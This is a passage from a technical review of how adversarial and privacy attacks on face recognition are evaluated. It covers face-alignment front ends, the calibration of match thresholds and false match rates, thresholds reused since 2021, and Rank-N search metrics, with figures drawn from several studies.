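Once the team calibrated a threshold for each front end, those losses disappeared. AMT-GAN's success rate was 14.1% on whole photographs and 12.8% on aligned crops. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −4.2 to +1.5 points, so the data showed no clear difference. DiffAM's rate rose by 8.1 points, almost entirely because of MobileFace, although the team's DiffAM images scored far below the published level to begin with.

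Despite these results, impersonation may still depend on the choice of front end. Both makeup tools produce coarse patterns, which lost only 2.0 and 1.2 points when the sampling grid moved by half an output pixel. MI-FGSM, which produces a fine-grained pattern, had the largest dodging losses, but the preprint has no matching impersonation test for it. The difference between the dodging and impersonation results could therefore come from the type of attack as much as from the task. Until someone runs that test, an evaluator has no basis for applying the dodging losses to a published impersonation rate, and should score the files through an aligned front end instead.

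### When the success rate hides the change

A success rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so near either end it barely responds to changes in the underlying similarities, an effect called saturation. The rate changes only when photographs cross the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and a different front end raises every altered photograph's similarity to the source by 0.04. A photograph that goes from 0.28 to 0.32 no longer succeeds at dodging, but one that goes from 0.10 to 0.14 still does, and one that goes from 0.50 to 0.54 still fails.

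Parlayıcı and colleagues showed this by varying the maximum change that MI-FGSM could make to each pixel. The table shows the attack's dodging rate on whole photographs, how many percentage points that rate fell on aligned crops, and the average change in cosine similarity between the two front ends. A negative change means that the altered photograph was more similar to its source in the aligned crop.

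| Maximum change per pixel (of 255) | Rate on whole photographs | Loss on aligned crops | Cosine shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | 2.7 | −0.030 |
| 12 | 25.2% | 11.0 | −0.037 |
| 16 | 59.6% | 22.2 | −0.037 |
| 21 | 84.5% | 20.1 | −0.034 |
| 26 | 93.2% | 10.7 | −0.032 |
| 32 | 96.3% | 5.2 | −0.028 |

Losses in success rate vary by a factor of 8.2, while cosine shifts vary by a factor of only 1.34. An evaluator who tested only the strongest setting would see a loss of 5.2 points and might conclude that the front end hardly matters. At half that strength, the loss is 22.2 points, although the embeddings shift by a similar amount. Similarly, SSM-Attack lost only 6.9 points in the main test partly because its success rate started at 92.9%.

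### The paired cosine shift

The preprint's cosine measure compares the two front ends without using a threshold. For each altered photograph, let c be its cosine similarity to its own unaltered original, and let τ be the threshold for the front end in use. The margin m is the distance by which dodging succeeds:

m = τ − c

A positive margin means that the photograph dodges. The change in margin from whole photograph to aligned crop is

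m_aligned − m_whole = (τ_aligned − τ_whole) − (c_aligned − c_whole)

Part of this change has nothing to do with the attack. An unaltered photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself under both front ends, so its margin changes by exactly τ_aligned − τ_whole. Subtracting that leaves the paired cosine shift:

Δcos = c_whole − c_aligned

The paired cosine shift is the similarity for the whole photograph minus the similarity for the aligned crop, so it does not depend on either threshold. For example, suppose an altered photograph has a similarity of 0.30 as a whole photograph, where the threshold is 0.40, and 0.35 as an aligned crop, where the threshold is 0.29. Its margin, the similarity minus the threshold, falls from +0.06 for the crop to −0.10 for the whole photograph, a change of −0.16. The difference between the thresholds accounts for −0.11 of that change, and the paired cosine shift accounts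 for the remaining −0.05.

An evaluator who disagrees with the team's thresholds can therefore still use its cosine shifts. The shifts also help with the unequal settings in the TIP-IM comparison. When the team gave all four attacks the same pixel limit and number of iterations, the shift was still positive for TIP-IM (+0.184) and negative for MI-FGSM (−0.046). DI-FGSM had a shift of +0.006 and TI-FGSM one of −0.029. However, TIP-IM used more computation because it considered ten possible targets at each step.

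The cancellation depends on comparing each altered photograph with its own original. If the comparison picture is another picture of the source, or a picture of the target, the original's similarity to it is not 1 and may differ between front ends, so the evaluator has to measure that difference and subtract it too.

We can't tell from a cosine shift of −0.05 alone how many people a system would identify, because that also depends on the threshold, how close the photographs' scores already were to it, and who is in the gallery. The same shift can also matter more on one recogniser than on another. Papers should report cosine shifts alongside success rates at calibrated thresholds rather than in place of them.

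Averaging the shift across recognisers can also mislead. On FFHQ, SSM-Attack's shift was −0.099 on IR152, −0.060 on IRSE50, −0.030 on FaceNet and +0.136 on MobileFace, an average of −0.013. The average on the three newer recognisers was −0.142, which the preprint describes as 10.7 times larger. Most of that ratio arises because MobileFace's positive shift offsets most of the negative shifts in the first average. Without MobileFace, the average on the older recognisers is −0.063, and the average on the newer ones is a little over twice as large.

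Against the newer recognisers, attacks still succeeded much less often on aligned crops than on whole photographs. MI-FGSM's success rate fell from 40.9% on whole photographs to 1.9% on aligned crops, and SSM-Attack's fell from 75.5% to 35.1%. The team's results on two commercial services were also closer to its aligned-crop figures than to its whole-photograph figures.

### The choice of detector

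Detectors draw different boxes around the same face, which matters most when the front end crops to the box without aligning. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) compared seven detectors on 3,000 CelebA-HQ images of 300 people. They prepared and scored the photographs with the same ArcFace model, so only the front end differed. They measured dodging with MI-FGSM, TIP-IM and LowKey, an older privacy tool, at thresholds with a 5% false match rate.

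When preparation and scoring used the same detector, the success rates were 99% or 100%. LowKey's rate fell to 22% when the photographs were prepared with the MediaPipe detector and scored with OpenCV's. The rate fell much less between detectors that draw similar boxes, staying at 98% or higher for every combination of MTCNN, RetinaFace and YOLOv8.

The success rate was also clearly saturated in one comparison. LowKey photographs prepared with MTCNN had an average similarity to their originals of −0.58 when scored with MTCNN and +0.56 when scored with the Dlib detector, but the success rate fell only from 100% to 96%. In another pair of tests, the average similarity was almost the same, 0.71 with OpenCV and 0.72 with Dlib, but the success rates were 22% and 80%. Croft and colleagues set a separate threshold for each front end, which probably explains much of that difference.

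They also compared four interpolation methods, the formulas that calculate new pixel values during a resize. Switching between them after preparation made little difference. The one odd result was that MI-FGSM photographs prepared with nearest-neighbour interpolation remained very similar to their originals under all four methods, because the attack had failed during preparation. The small effect of interpolation fits with Parlayıcı and colleagues' finding that the sampling positions and the scale matter most.

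Croft and colleagues started from already aligned images and did not study alignment itself. Alignment seems to remove much of the difference between detectors, because it moves the face to the same template whichever detector supplies the landmarks. In the preprint's main test, replacing MTCNN with RetinaFace changed the aligned rates by at most 1.5 points, although that compares only two detectors.

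The two studies also differ in which photograph the detector receives. In most of their tests, Croft and colleagues reused the box from the original photograph. When they ran MTCNN again on the altered photographs, the boxes moved slightly and LowKey's average similarity to the original rose from −0.58 to −0.30. This made the attack weaker, even though it had been prepared for that detector and recogniser. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that the shift in landmarks made dodging slightly more successful. They attribute the disagreement to how the patterns were prepared. A pattern tuned to one exact box becomes less effective when the box moves, whereas with a pattern tuned to the whole photograph, the shift mainly misaligns the face and makes it harder to recognise. In either case, an evaluator should run the detector on the altered photograph, since a deployed system has no access to the original.

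## Setting the match threshold

Changing the front end changes the similarity scores between strangers as well as the score between an altered photograph and its target, so each combination of recogniser and front end needs its own match threshold. Most of the makeup-based evaluations instead reuse four fixed thresholds from 2021, which accept more than the papers' nominal 1% of strangers.

### Calibrating on strangers

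To calibrate a threshold, an evaluator measures how similar the embeddings of different people are when nobody has altered the photographs:

1. Collect labelled, unaltered photographs of n people, one photograph each.
2. Pass them all through the front end and the recogniser under test.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair. There are M = n(n − 1)/2 of them, and because each shows two different people, researchers call them impostor pairs.
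4. Choose the threshold that only the desired share of these similarities exceeds.

If cⱼ is the similarity of impostor pair j, the false match rate at a threshold τ is

FMR(τ) = (1 / M) × Σⱼ 1[cⱼ > τ]

For an FMR of 1%, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the impostor similarities.

Five photographs form ten pairs. Suppose the pairs' similarities are −0.06, −0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.31. A threshold of 0.25 leaves one pair above it, so the FMR is 10%. A threshold of 0.20 leaves two, so the FMR is 20%. Ten pairs are too few to set a threshold for a 1% FMR, because each pair counts for 10%.

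Parlayıcı and colleagues first calibrated the threshold on 500 photographs from FFHQ. FFHQ has no identity labels, so they had to assume that no two photographs showed the same person. Two photographs of the same person would be wrongly counted as an impostor pair, with a very high similarity. They then repeated the work with 500 labelled people from CelebA-HQ.

The people in the attack test should stay out of the calibration set. Before any alteration, a source and a target are an ordinary impostor pair, so if they were included, their scores would help set the threshold used to judge the attack. A target whose embedding is unusually close to many other faces would raise the threshold, which would partly hide how easy that target is to match. Adding one more person to the test could also shift the threshold and change the results for everyone else. An operator sets the threshold without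 knowing who will attack, and a separate calibration set reproduces that situation.

People from the recogniser's training data don't belong in the set either. Training pushes their embeddings apart, so they are likely to look less similar to one another than people the recogniser hasn't seen, which would make the threshold too low. Kim and colleagues calibrated on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 490,623 images of 10,572 people, to avoid overlap with the training data. Three of their four recognisers were trained on datasets derived from a different collection, MS1M.

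Even with suitable people, the threshold depends on the kind of photograph. For a ResNet-50, one of the newer recognisers that Parlayıcı and colleagues tested, the threshold for a 1% FMR on aligned crops was 0.146 with FFHQ, 0.165 with CelebA-HQ and 0.186 with LADN. The calibration photographs should therefore resemble the ones in the attack test.

A threshold calibrated with one front end can give a much higher false match rate (FMR) with another. Parlayıcı and colleagues took the thresholds of three newer recognisers for aligned 112-pixel crops and applied them to the same unaltered photographs under other front ends. The FMR stayed between 0.97% and 1.11% with other versions of alignment, but rose to 1.34–2.68% on whole photographs and 2.56–8.86% on bounding boxes.

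All of this concerns one comparison at a time. A search of many images needs a stricter threshold.

### How many people a calibration needs

Five hundred photographs form 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. The table shows how many of those pairs should lie above the threshold at different FMRs, and gives the same count for a set of 4,096 people.

| FMR | Pairs above the threshold, 500 people | Pairs above the threshold, 4,096 people |
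|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,247 | 83,866 |
| 0.1% | 125 | 8,387 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 839 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.2 | 84 |
| 1 in a million | 0.12 | 8.4 |

At an FMR of one in a million, a set of 500 people will usually contain no pair above the correct threshold. The evaluator would have to set the threshold above the highest similarity in the set, without data on how far above. Even if all 124,750 pairs were independent and none scored above the chosen threshold, the true FMR could still be as high as about 24 in a million at 95% confidence.

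The pairs are not independent, because each photograph appears in 499 of them. One face that resembles many others can add dozens of high similarities. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling people rather than pairs. On whole photographs from CelebA-HQ, MobileFace had an FMR of 8.87% at its usual threshold, with a confidence interval of 7.37% to 10.21%. Treating the pairs as independent would have given an interval about one ninth as wide.

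Resampling draws some people more than once, and a person compared with their own copy has a similarity of 1. With 500 people, this adds about 250 spurious pairs to a tail that should hold about 1,247, so the evaluator has to remove them.

For an FMR of 1%, 500 people are enough for most purposes. On aligned crops from CelebA-HQ, the calibrated threshold for IR152 was 0.191, with an interval from 0.186 to 0.196.

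Kim and colleagues needed a threshold with a false match rate of one in a million, the rate the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses to report its verification tests. Their three test datasets each have only 3,000 to 3,500 pairs of different people, too few to measure that rate. A larger benchmark, IJB-C, has enough pairs, but it represents each person by the average embedding of several photographs, so its thresholds do not apply to single images. Kim and colleagues instead drew 4,096 people at random from CASIA-WebFace, took one photograph of each, and found the threshold from all the pairs. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of chance in any one sample, but every sample comes from the same 10,572 people.

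The resulting thresholds have an odd jump at the lowest FMR. For ViT-KPRPE, one of the recognisers, the threshold rises by about 0.05 with each tenfold cut in the FMR, from 0.139 at 1% to 0.301 at one in 100,000. The last cut, to one in a million, raises it by 0.22, to 0.520. The thresholds for the other three recognisers rise by 0.16 to 0.23 at this last cut.

Only about eight pairs per draw lie above the strictest threshold, so a few people who appear in CASIA-WebFace under two different names could produce such a jump. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the threshold is stricter than one in a million and the paper's success rates at that setting are too low. Kim and colleagues also consider their thresholds conservative, but their reason is that CASIA-WebFace often gave thresholds similar to or higher than those from the test datasets at 1% and 0.1%, where they could compare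 them.

### Four constants from 2021

Ten of the thirteen methods in Parlayıcı and colleagues' survey use the same four thresholds: 0.167 for IR152, 0.241 for IRSE50, 0.409 for FaceNet and 0.302 for MobileFace. The earliest copy they could date is in Adv-Makeup's test code, in a version from 25 July 2021. That file lists three values for each recogniser, labelled with FMRs of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The four thresholds are the values labelled 1%.

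The next paper, Hu and colleagues' AMT-GAN, defines the attack success rate at a 1% false acceptance rate in its supplement and gives the four threshold values, "following Adv-Makeup". The project released its code on 15 April 2022, according to its code page, CGCL-codes' *AMT-GAN* (2022). The page also offers the pre-trained recognisers as a download, so anyone who built on AMT-GAN could get the models and the thresholds together.

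The same numbers, to six decimal places, later appear in the code for CLIP2Protect, DiffAM, Adv-Diffusion, TCA², DiffProtect and the method by Salar and colleagues. The GIFT and Adv-CPG papers also give them, but neither team has released its evaluation code. In CLIP2Protect, the four numbers are in the function that counts successes, with no note of which front end they belong to. Of the three remaining methods, TIP-IM has its own calibration, DiffPrivate uses a different set of values, and Protego reports search results without a threshold.

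Parlayıcı and colleagues found no paper in this chain that explains where the values came from. Someone may well have calibrated them properly, but nobody recorded which photographs and front end were used. The best clue is how the values behave, so the next table compares them with thresholds that the team calibrated for a 1% FMR on its 500 FFHQ photographs.

| Recogniser | Inherited constant | Calibrated, aligned crop | Calibrated, whole photograph | FMR at the constant, aligned crop | FMR at the constant, whole photograph |
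|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

The constants give an FMR of 0.8% to 2.0% on aligned crops, reasonably close to the nominal 1%, and 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photographs. They therefore look like thresholds for aligned faces. This would fit their origin, since the faces in Adv-Makeup's dataset were already aligned. Most of the later methods applied them to whole photographs or bounding boxes.

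Whole photographs of different people tend to be more similar to each other than aligned crops are, because they share backgrounds and framing. The effect is largest for MobileFace, where the average similarity between two different people was 0.018 on aligned crops and 0.090 on whole photographs.

The labelled CelebA-HQ photographs showed the same pattern, with FMRs of 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops and 1.5% to 8.9% on whole photographs. The confidence intervals for the two front ends overlapped for FaceNet but not for the other three recognisers. On whole photographs, MobileFace had the highest rate and FaceNet the lowest, at 1.54%. This may help explain why, in Le and Woo's results, unaltered photographs matched their assigned targets most often on MobileFace and least often on FaceNet.

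### Why the error helps one task and hurts the other

On whole photographs, MobileFace's inherited threshold is 0.302 and its calibrated threshold is 0.402. An altered photograph with a similarity of 0.35 to the target counts as a successful impersonation at the inherited threshold but not at the calibrated one. If an altered photograph has a similarity of 0.35 to its source, the system still matches it to the source at 0.302, so it counts as a failed attempt at dodging, while at 0.402 it would count as a success. A threshold that is too low therefore raises the measured success rate for impersonation and lowers it for dodging.

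Parlayıcı and colleagues measured the effect on impersonation by scoring their AMT-GAN and DiffAM images at both the inherited constants and the calibrated thresholds. On whole photographs, calibration lowered AMT-GAN's average success rate from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%. Each tool's apparent success fell by more than half with the same images and front end.

The drop is much larger than the error in the FMR, which was only a few percentage points. Few strangers' photographs have similarities just above the inherited threshold, but an attack moves many photographs into that range. To correct an inflated success rate, an evaluator has to score the similarities again rather than subtract the excess FMR.

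These runs also do not show that the published figures should be halved, because they started well below the published levels. The size of a threshold correction depends on how many photographs have similarities between the two thresholds, and a stronger attack might have more of its photographs above both. For DiffAM, the published average was 75.79%, against the team's 31.6%. DiffAM's own scoring code gave 30.8% on the team's images, so the difference arose when the team generated the images, not when it scored them. The DiffAM paper averages over five reference makeup pictures, while the released code uses one by default. For one target, using all five raised the rate from 33.8% to 40.0%, closing only a small part of the gap.

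The inherited constants understated how much alignment reduces the dodging rate, because they lower that rate more on whole photographs than on aligned crops. With these constants, MI-FGSM appeared to lose 19.3 percentage points on aligned crops, but it lost 30.5 at calibrated thresholds. When the team normalised the inputs as the released code does, SSM-Attack appeared to gain 6.0 points from alignment, but it lost 2.1 at calibrated thresholds.

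Papers often report impersonation and dodging rates side by side. If both use the same low thresholds, the impersonation rate is too high and the dodging rate is too low, so the attack appears better at impersonation, relative to dodging, than it is.

### What happens at stricter thresholds

A bank would not accept a system that lets in one stranger in a hundred, so a success rate measured at an FMR of 1% is weak evidence of how well an attack would work against a bank's system. Wang and colleagues used an even looser threshold on InsightFace, set at the equal error rate.

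Kim and colleagues tested stricter thresholds on openly available recognisers. Their attack and an earlier one of the same type both generate a new face from up to 100 similarity scores that the system returns. The table gives the success rates on LFW for two of these recognisers. The variant replaces Kim and colleagues' face generator with an existing one, Arc2Face.

| Recogniser | Attack | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
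|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-KPRPE | Earlier attack | 88.93% | 63.97% | 0.57% |
| ViT-KPRPE | New attack | 99.96% | 99.63% | 32.63% |
| TopoFR | Earlier attack | 98.83% | 91.57% | 24.13% |
| TopoFR | Variant with Arc2Face | 99.27% | 93.27% | 19.87% |
| TopoFR | New attack | 100% | 100% | 89.27% |

On TopoFR at one in 10,000, all three attacks succeed almost every time. At one in a million, the new attack succeeds more than three times as often as the earlier one. The threshold can also change the ranking. The variant narrowly beats the earlier attack at the first two thresholds but falls behind it at the third.

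In a separate analysis, Kim and colleagues also report that only about 0.2% of the earlier attack's faces passed the one-in-a-million threshold on ViT-KPRPE. Comparing that figure with the new attack's range of 32.63% to 89.27% over three recognisers would exaggerate the improvement, because the earlier attack reached 24.13% on TopoFR and 20.50% on SphereFace-R, the other two recognisers.

The similarities explain the collapse on ViT-KPRPE. In the separate analysis, the earlier attack's faces had an average similarity of 0.33 to their targets, which is above the threshold for one in 100,000 (0.301) but far below the one for one in a million (0.520). The result therefore depends heavily on the unexplained jump between those thresholds. If the correct threshold were nearer 0.36, as the earlier steps suggest, many more of those faces would probably have passed. The new attack would still do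 better, but the earlier one would not look like a near-total failure.

Strict thresholds also reject real users. At the one-in-a-million threshold, ViT-KPRPE accepted 95.43% of genuine pairs on LFW, but only 53.14% on CFP-FP, which pairs frontal photographs with profiles, and 32.03% on AgeDB, where the two photographs may be years apart. The new attack succeeded 50.33% of the time on AgeDB, more often than a genuine second photograph. This comparison favours the attack, because its scores came from the same picture that the system stored, while the genuine user supplied a different one. Even so, an operator could not easily use a threshold that rejects two thirds of real users, so a success rate at that setting describes a system that is unlikely to be used with photographs of this kind.

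### One operating point or several

The results above are a good reason to report more than one operating point (an FMR and its threshold). A single point can hide a large difference between two attacks or rank them in the wrong order, and different readers run systems with different thresholds. Reporting more points takes little extra work, because the evaluator already has all the similarities and only has to count again. The evaluation script *eval_SAR_TMR.py* (Otroshi, 2024), from the Idiap Research Institute, reads the scores of impostor pairs and loops over FMRs of 1% and 0.1%. The size of the calibration set limits how low the FMR can go. With 500 people, 0.1% is feasible, but at 0.01% about twelve pairs would determine the threshold.

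The argument for staying at 1% is that older tables use it. Hu and colleagues adopted Adv-Makeup's thresholds and later teams did the same, so a paper that reported results only at one in a million could not be compared with theirs. This justifies keeping a 1% column, but not reporting 1% alone. The older tables are also less comparable than their shared thresholds suggest. The papers on DiffAM and Adv-CPG both quote the same four thresholds and both score AMT-GAN on CelebA-HQ, but their figures for the same recogniser differ by up to 23.7 percentage points.

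A new evaluation can serve both purposes by reporting the success rate at the inherited constant, the FMR that constant produces on the front end in use, and the success rates at a calibrated FMR of 1% and at stricter settings. It should state every threshold, because readers can't check the calibration from a nominal FMR alone. Kim and colleagues also plot the success rate against the threshold as a continuous curve, so readers can look up the result at a threshold they choose.

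## Rank-1 and Rank-5 targeted success in one-to-many search

A search tool can return the most similar gallery images without applying a match threshold. Researchers then score an attack by the target's rank in the results, usually by whether the target comes first or in the top five. They may also check whether the source has dropped out of those positions.

### Rank-N-T and Rank-N-UT

Yang and colleagues define two measures in their TIP-IM paper. For each altered photograph, or probe, the recogniser ranks all the gallery images from most to least similar. Rank-N-T is the share of probes for which at least one of the first N images shows the target. Rank-N-UT is the share for which none of the first N images shows the source.

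For probe i, let r_T(i) be the position of the highest-placed image of the target and r_S(i) the position of the highest-placed image of the source. Over K probes,

Rank-N-T = (100% / K) × Σᵢ 1[r_T(i) ≤ N]

Rank-N-UT = (100% / K) × Σᵢ 1[r_S(i) > N]

For the same photographs and gallery, Rank-5-T can never be lower than Rank-1-T, because a target in first place is also in the first five. Similarly, Rank-5-UT can never be higher than Rank-1-UT, because a source outside the first five is also outside first place.

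The letters stand for "targeted" and "untargeted", but they describe the success condition rather than the attack. Yang and colleagues report both measures for photographs from targeted attacks.

Both measures count images, not people. If the six gallery images most similar to the probe are of the source and the seventh is of the target, the attack fails Rank-5-T, but a service that lists each person only once would show the target in second place.

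At N = 1, every Rank-1-T success is also a Rank-1-UT success, because the source cannot come first when the target does. In the remaining Rank-1-UT successes, a distractor came first. Subtracting Rank-1-T from Rank-1-UT therefore gives the share of searches that ranked a distractor first.

### What TIP-IM achieved

Yang and colleagues took one probe from each of 500 people in LFW and searched a gallery of about 10,000 images, which included other photographs of the sources and of ten targets. A match to any of the ten targets counted as a success. They prepared the probes using one recogniser at a time (the surrogate), then tested them on that model (white-box) and on five others (black-box). The table gives the white-box result and the mean black-box result for each surrogate.

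| Surrogate model | White-box Rank-1-T | White-box Rank-5-T | Black-box Rank-1-T | Black-box Rank-5-T | Black-box Rank-1-UT | Black-box Rank-5-UT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 97.2% | 98.8% | 36.6% | 58.1% | 78.5% | 67.9% |
| MobileFace | 96.6% | 99.2% | 32.1% | 52.2% | 78.3% | 66.5% |
| ResNet50 | 95.6% | 98.2% | 28.4% | 46.4% | 83.9% | 71.0% |

In the white-box tests, Rank-1-T is so high that Rank-5-T can be only slightly higher. In the black-box tests, Rank-5-T is 18 to 21 percentage points higher than Rank-1-T, while Rank-5-UT is 11 to 13 points lower than Rank-1-UT.

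The best surrogate also depends on whether the measure is targeted or untargeted. ArcFace gives the highest black-box Rank-1-T and ResNet50 the lowest, but ResNet50 gives the highest Rank-1-UT. Yang and colleagues recommend ArcFace or a combination of models. On these averages, ResNet50 would work better for a user who only wants the search to return someone else.

The results behind these averages differ widely between recognisers. The next table gives the results for the photographs prepared on ArcFace. The share of searches in which a distractor ranked first is calculated from the two Rank-1 columns.

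| Recogniser tested | Rank-1-T | Rank-5-T | Rank-1-UT | Rank-5-UT | Distractor first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (white-box) | 97.2% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 0.2% |
| MobileFace | 69.8% | 90.6% | 79.4% | 68.8% | 9.6% |
| ResNet50 | 56.0% | 80.6% | 70.4% | 56.8% | 14.4% |
| FaceNet | 32.8% | 56.2% | 73.4% | 63.4% | 40.6% |
| SphereFace | 13.2% | 32.0% | 85.2% | 76.6% | 72.0% |
| CosFace | 11.4% | 31.0% | 84.0% | 73.8% | 72.6% |

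In more than four out of five searches on SphereFace and CosFace, someone other than the source ranks first, usually a distractor rather than the target. Yang and colleagues chose targeted protection partly to avoid involving strangers, and the attack mostly failed to do that on these two models. The tables don't include results for unaltered photographs, so it isn't clear how many of these searches would have ranked a stranger first without the attack.

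The source can remain in the first five results even when Rank-5-T is high. With MobileFace, the target is in the first five for 90.6% of probes and the source for 31.2%. These add up to 121.8%, so at least 21.8% of the searches returned both people, and someone reviewing those five faces could still pick out the source.

The choice of N also affects comparisons between attacks. With ArcFace as the surrogate and MobileFace as the recogniser under test, TIP-IM's Rank-1-T is 69.8%, about four times the 16.8% of DIM, an older attack. At Rank-5-T, TIP-IM reaches 90.6% and DIM 48.0%, less than a twofold difference. The gap narrows because many of DIM's photographs placed a target in the top five but not first.

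Yang and colleagues found an even larger gap between N = 1 and N = 5 on a commercial search service run by Tencent. A target ranked first for 6 of 20 altered photographs and in the first five for 16, giving a Rank-1-T of 30% and a Rank-5-T of 80%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 12% to 54% and 56% to 94%. The paper does not report Rank-N-UT for this test, so the source could still have ranked first in up to 14 searches.

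### Two probes that split the measures

The same photograph can succeed by rank and fail by threshold, or the reverse. The example below uses two invented probes and a threshold of 0.24, close to the value many papers use for IRSE50. Each gallery also contains other images, all with lower similarities than those listed.

| Position | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source, 0.62 | Target, 0.20 |
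| 2 | Source, 0.55 | Distractor, 0.18 |
| 3 | Distractor, 0.51 | Source, 0.15 |
| 4 | Target, 0.48 | Another distractor, below 0.15 |

The first probe's similarity to the target is twice the match threshold, but three other images are more similar to the probe. For the second probe, the target ranks first, but its similarity is below the threshold. Their results on each measure are as follows.

| Measure | First probe | Second probe |
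|---|---|---|
| ASR for impersonation at 0.24 | success | failure |
| Dodging at 0.24 | failure | success |
| Rank-1-T | failure | success |
| Rank-5-T | success | success |
| Rank-1-UT | failure | success |
| Rank-5-UT | failure | failure |

Only the first probe counts as a successful impersonation under ASR, and only the second does under Rank-1-T. Both count under Rank-5-T, although neither achieves everything an impersonator would want.

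The disagreement arises because a rank depends only on the order of the similarities. Subtracting 0.30 from every similarity for the first probe would leave the ranks unchanged, but the target would fall from 0.48 to 0.18 and no longer match. Adding an image with a similarity of 0.21 to the second gallery would push the target out of first place without changing the altered photograph's similarity to anyone already there.

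An evaluator can calculate a rank without calibrating a threshold, so the result doesn't depend on choosing the right one. The front end still matters, because changing it can raise the similarity to one person more than to another and so change the order. But a rank alone doesn't show whether the system would have accepted the match.

### Adding a threshold to the search

*Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a privacy tool that also edits faces. It keeps the usual threshold condition for verification, but for identification it requires the target to be more similar to the probe than every other gallery image is, with no minimum similarity.

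An open-set system, which can report that nobody matches, applies both conditions before it returns the target as its single answer. The success rate for such a system is

(100% / K) × Σᵢ 1[r_T(i) = 1 and cᵢ > τ]

where cᵢ is the similarity between the altered photograph and the target's most similar gallery image. Both invented probes fail at 0.24. The first search returns the source, and the second returns nobody. For a privacy user, the second result is a good one, since the system has failed to name anyone, but it is not an impersonation.

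Readers cannot calculate this combined rate from separate Rank-1-T and ASR figures. If the target ranks first for 60% of probes and its score exceeds the threshold for 70%, the share that meets both conditions could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, so the evaluator has to count it directly.

The threshold for a search must also account for the size of the gallery. Suppose the gallery contains one photograph of each of 1,000 strangers. At an FMR of 1%, an unaltered probe would match about ten of them on average. For only about 1% of searches to return any false match, the operator would need an FMR of about one in 100,000, assuming the comparisons are independent. If that raised the threshold in the first example to 0.50, the target would drop out of the results, while the source's two photographs and the distractor would remain.

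The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses terms for one-to-many search that help to keep these cases apart. A search is mated if the gallery contains the person in the probe, and non-mated if it does not. NIST then reports two error rates:

- The false negative identification rate, FNIR(N, R, T), is the share of mated searches in which the right person is outside the first R candidates or below the threshold T.
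- The false positive identification rate, FPIR(N, T), is the share of non-mated searches that return at least one candidate at or above T.

In NIST's notation, N is the number of people enrolled in the gallery, R is the rank and T is the threshold, but in "Rank-N-T", N is the rank and T means "targeted".

When the source is in the gallery, Rank-5-UT corresponds to an FNIR at R = 5 with no threshold, measured on altered photographs. NIST uses "investigation" for searches without a threshold, in which a person reviews the candidates, and "identification" for searches with a threshold that limits false positives. Most Rank-N results for attacks therefore apply to investigation.

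When the source is absent, the search is non-mated, and returning the target above the threshold is a false positive. But FPIR also counts searches that return a distractor above the threshold. Neither NIST rate distinguishes the target from other identities, so an evaluator who uses these terms still has to report targeted success separately, along with R, the threshold and the FPIR at that threshold.

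### Matching the target while still matching the source

The first probe matches both the target and the source. *PPR* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper on multi-identity samples, measures how often this happens. It alters LFW photographs with seven impersonation attacks, using MobileFace as the surrogate, and tests the altered photographs on MobileFace, IR152 and FaceNet, with thresholds set at an FMR of 0.1%.

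The multi-identity sample ratio is the share of successful impersonations that still match the source. If A is the set of altered photographs that match the source and B is the set that match the target, the ratio is |A ∩ B| / |B|. The table lists this ratio beside the impersonation ASR for the two black-box models.

| Attack | IR152: ASR | IR152: still match source | FaceNet: ASR | FaceNet: still match source |
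|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 18.4% | 95.6% | 32.9% | 75.7% |
| VMI | 13.6% | 97.0% | 20.2% | 88.6% |
| SSA | 13.8% | 98.6% | 19.6% | 92.8% |
| DFANet | 7.0% | 98.6% | 11.9% | 96.6% |
| SIA | 15.7% | 97.4% | 26.7% | 83.9% |
| BSR | 5.4% | 98.1% | 9.5% | 96.8% |
| BPFA | 15.8% | 96.2% | 17.8% | 92.1% |

On MobileFace, the surrogate model, all seven attacks matched the target every time, and only 0.3% to 15.1% of the photographs still matched the source. An evaluator who tested only this model could easily conclude that successful impersonation also means successful dodging.

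Based on the published rates for DI on FaceNet, about 8.0% of the photographs matched the target but not the source, 24.9% matched both, 10.2% matched neither, and 56.9% matched only the source. About three-quarters of the photographs counted in the 32.9% ASR therefore still matched the source.

These ratios are probably higher than they would be in many deployed systems. Zhou and colleagues measured dodging by comparing each altered image with the photograph it was made from, and a different photograph of the source would usually be less similar. The attacks were also designed only to match the target. When the team added a step that favoured dodging, DI's dodging rate on FaceNet doubled from 18.2% to 36.4%, while its average impersonation rate on the two black-box models rose only from 25.6% to 26.6%. Two attacks with similar impersonation rates can therefore differ greatly in how well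 they hide the source.

MAP may have the same weakness, because the identity term in Le and Woo's training objective brings the altered photograph closer to the target but does not push it away from the source. However, the ratios for Zhou and colleagues' pixel-based attacks may not apply to a tool that edits expressions.

A match to the source can cause a problem for the attacker only if the source's photographs are in the gallery. If a company has collected a user's pictures from social media, its search can still return that user. An intruder who wants to pass as an employee may never have enrolled in the employer's system, in which case it has no photograph of the intruder to match.

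Removing the source from the first probe's gallery moves the target from fourth place to second, behind the distractor. The attack still fails Rank-1-T, but it now passes Rank-1-UT and Rank-5-UT. Any photograph, altered or not, would pass both, because a search cannot return someone who is not in the gallery. Yang and colleagues therefore require at least one other image of the source in the gallery when they calculate Rank-N-UT.

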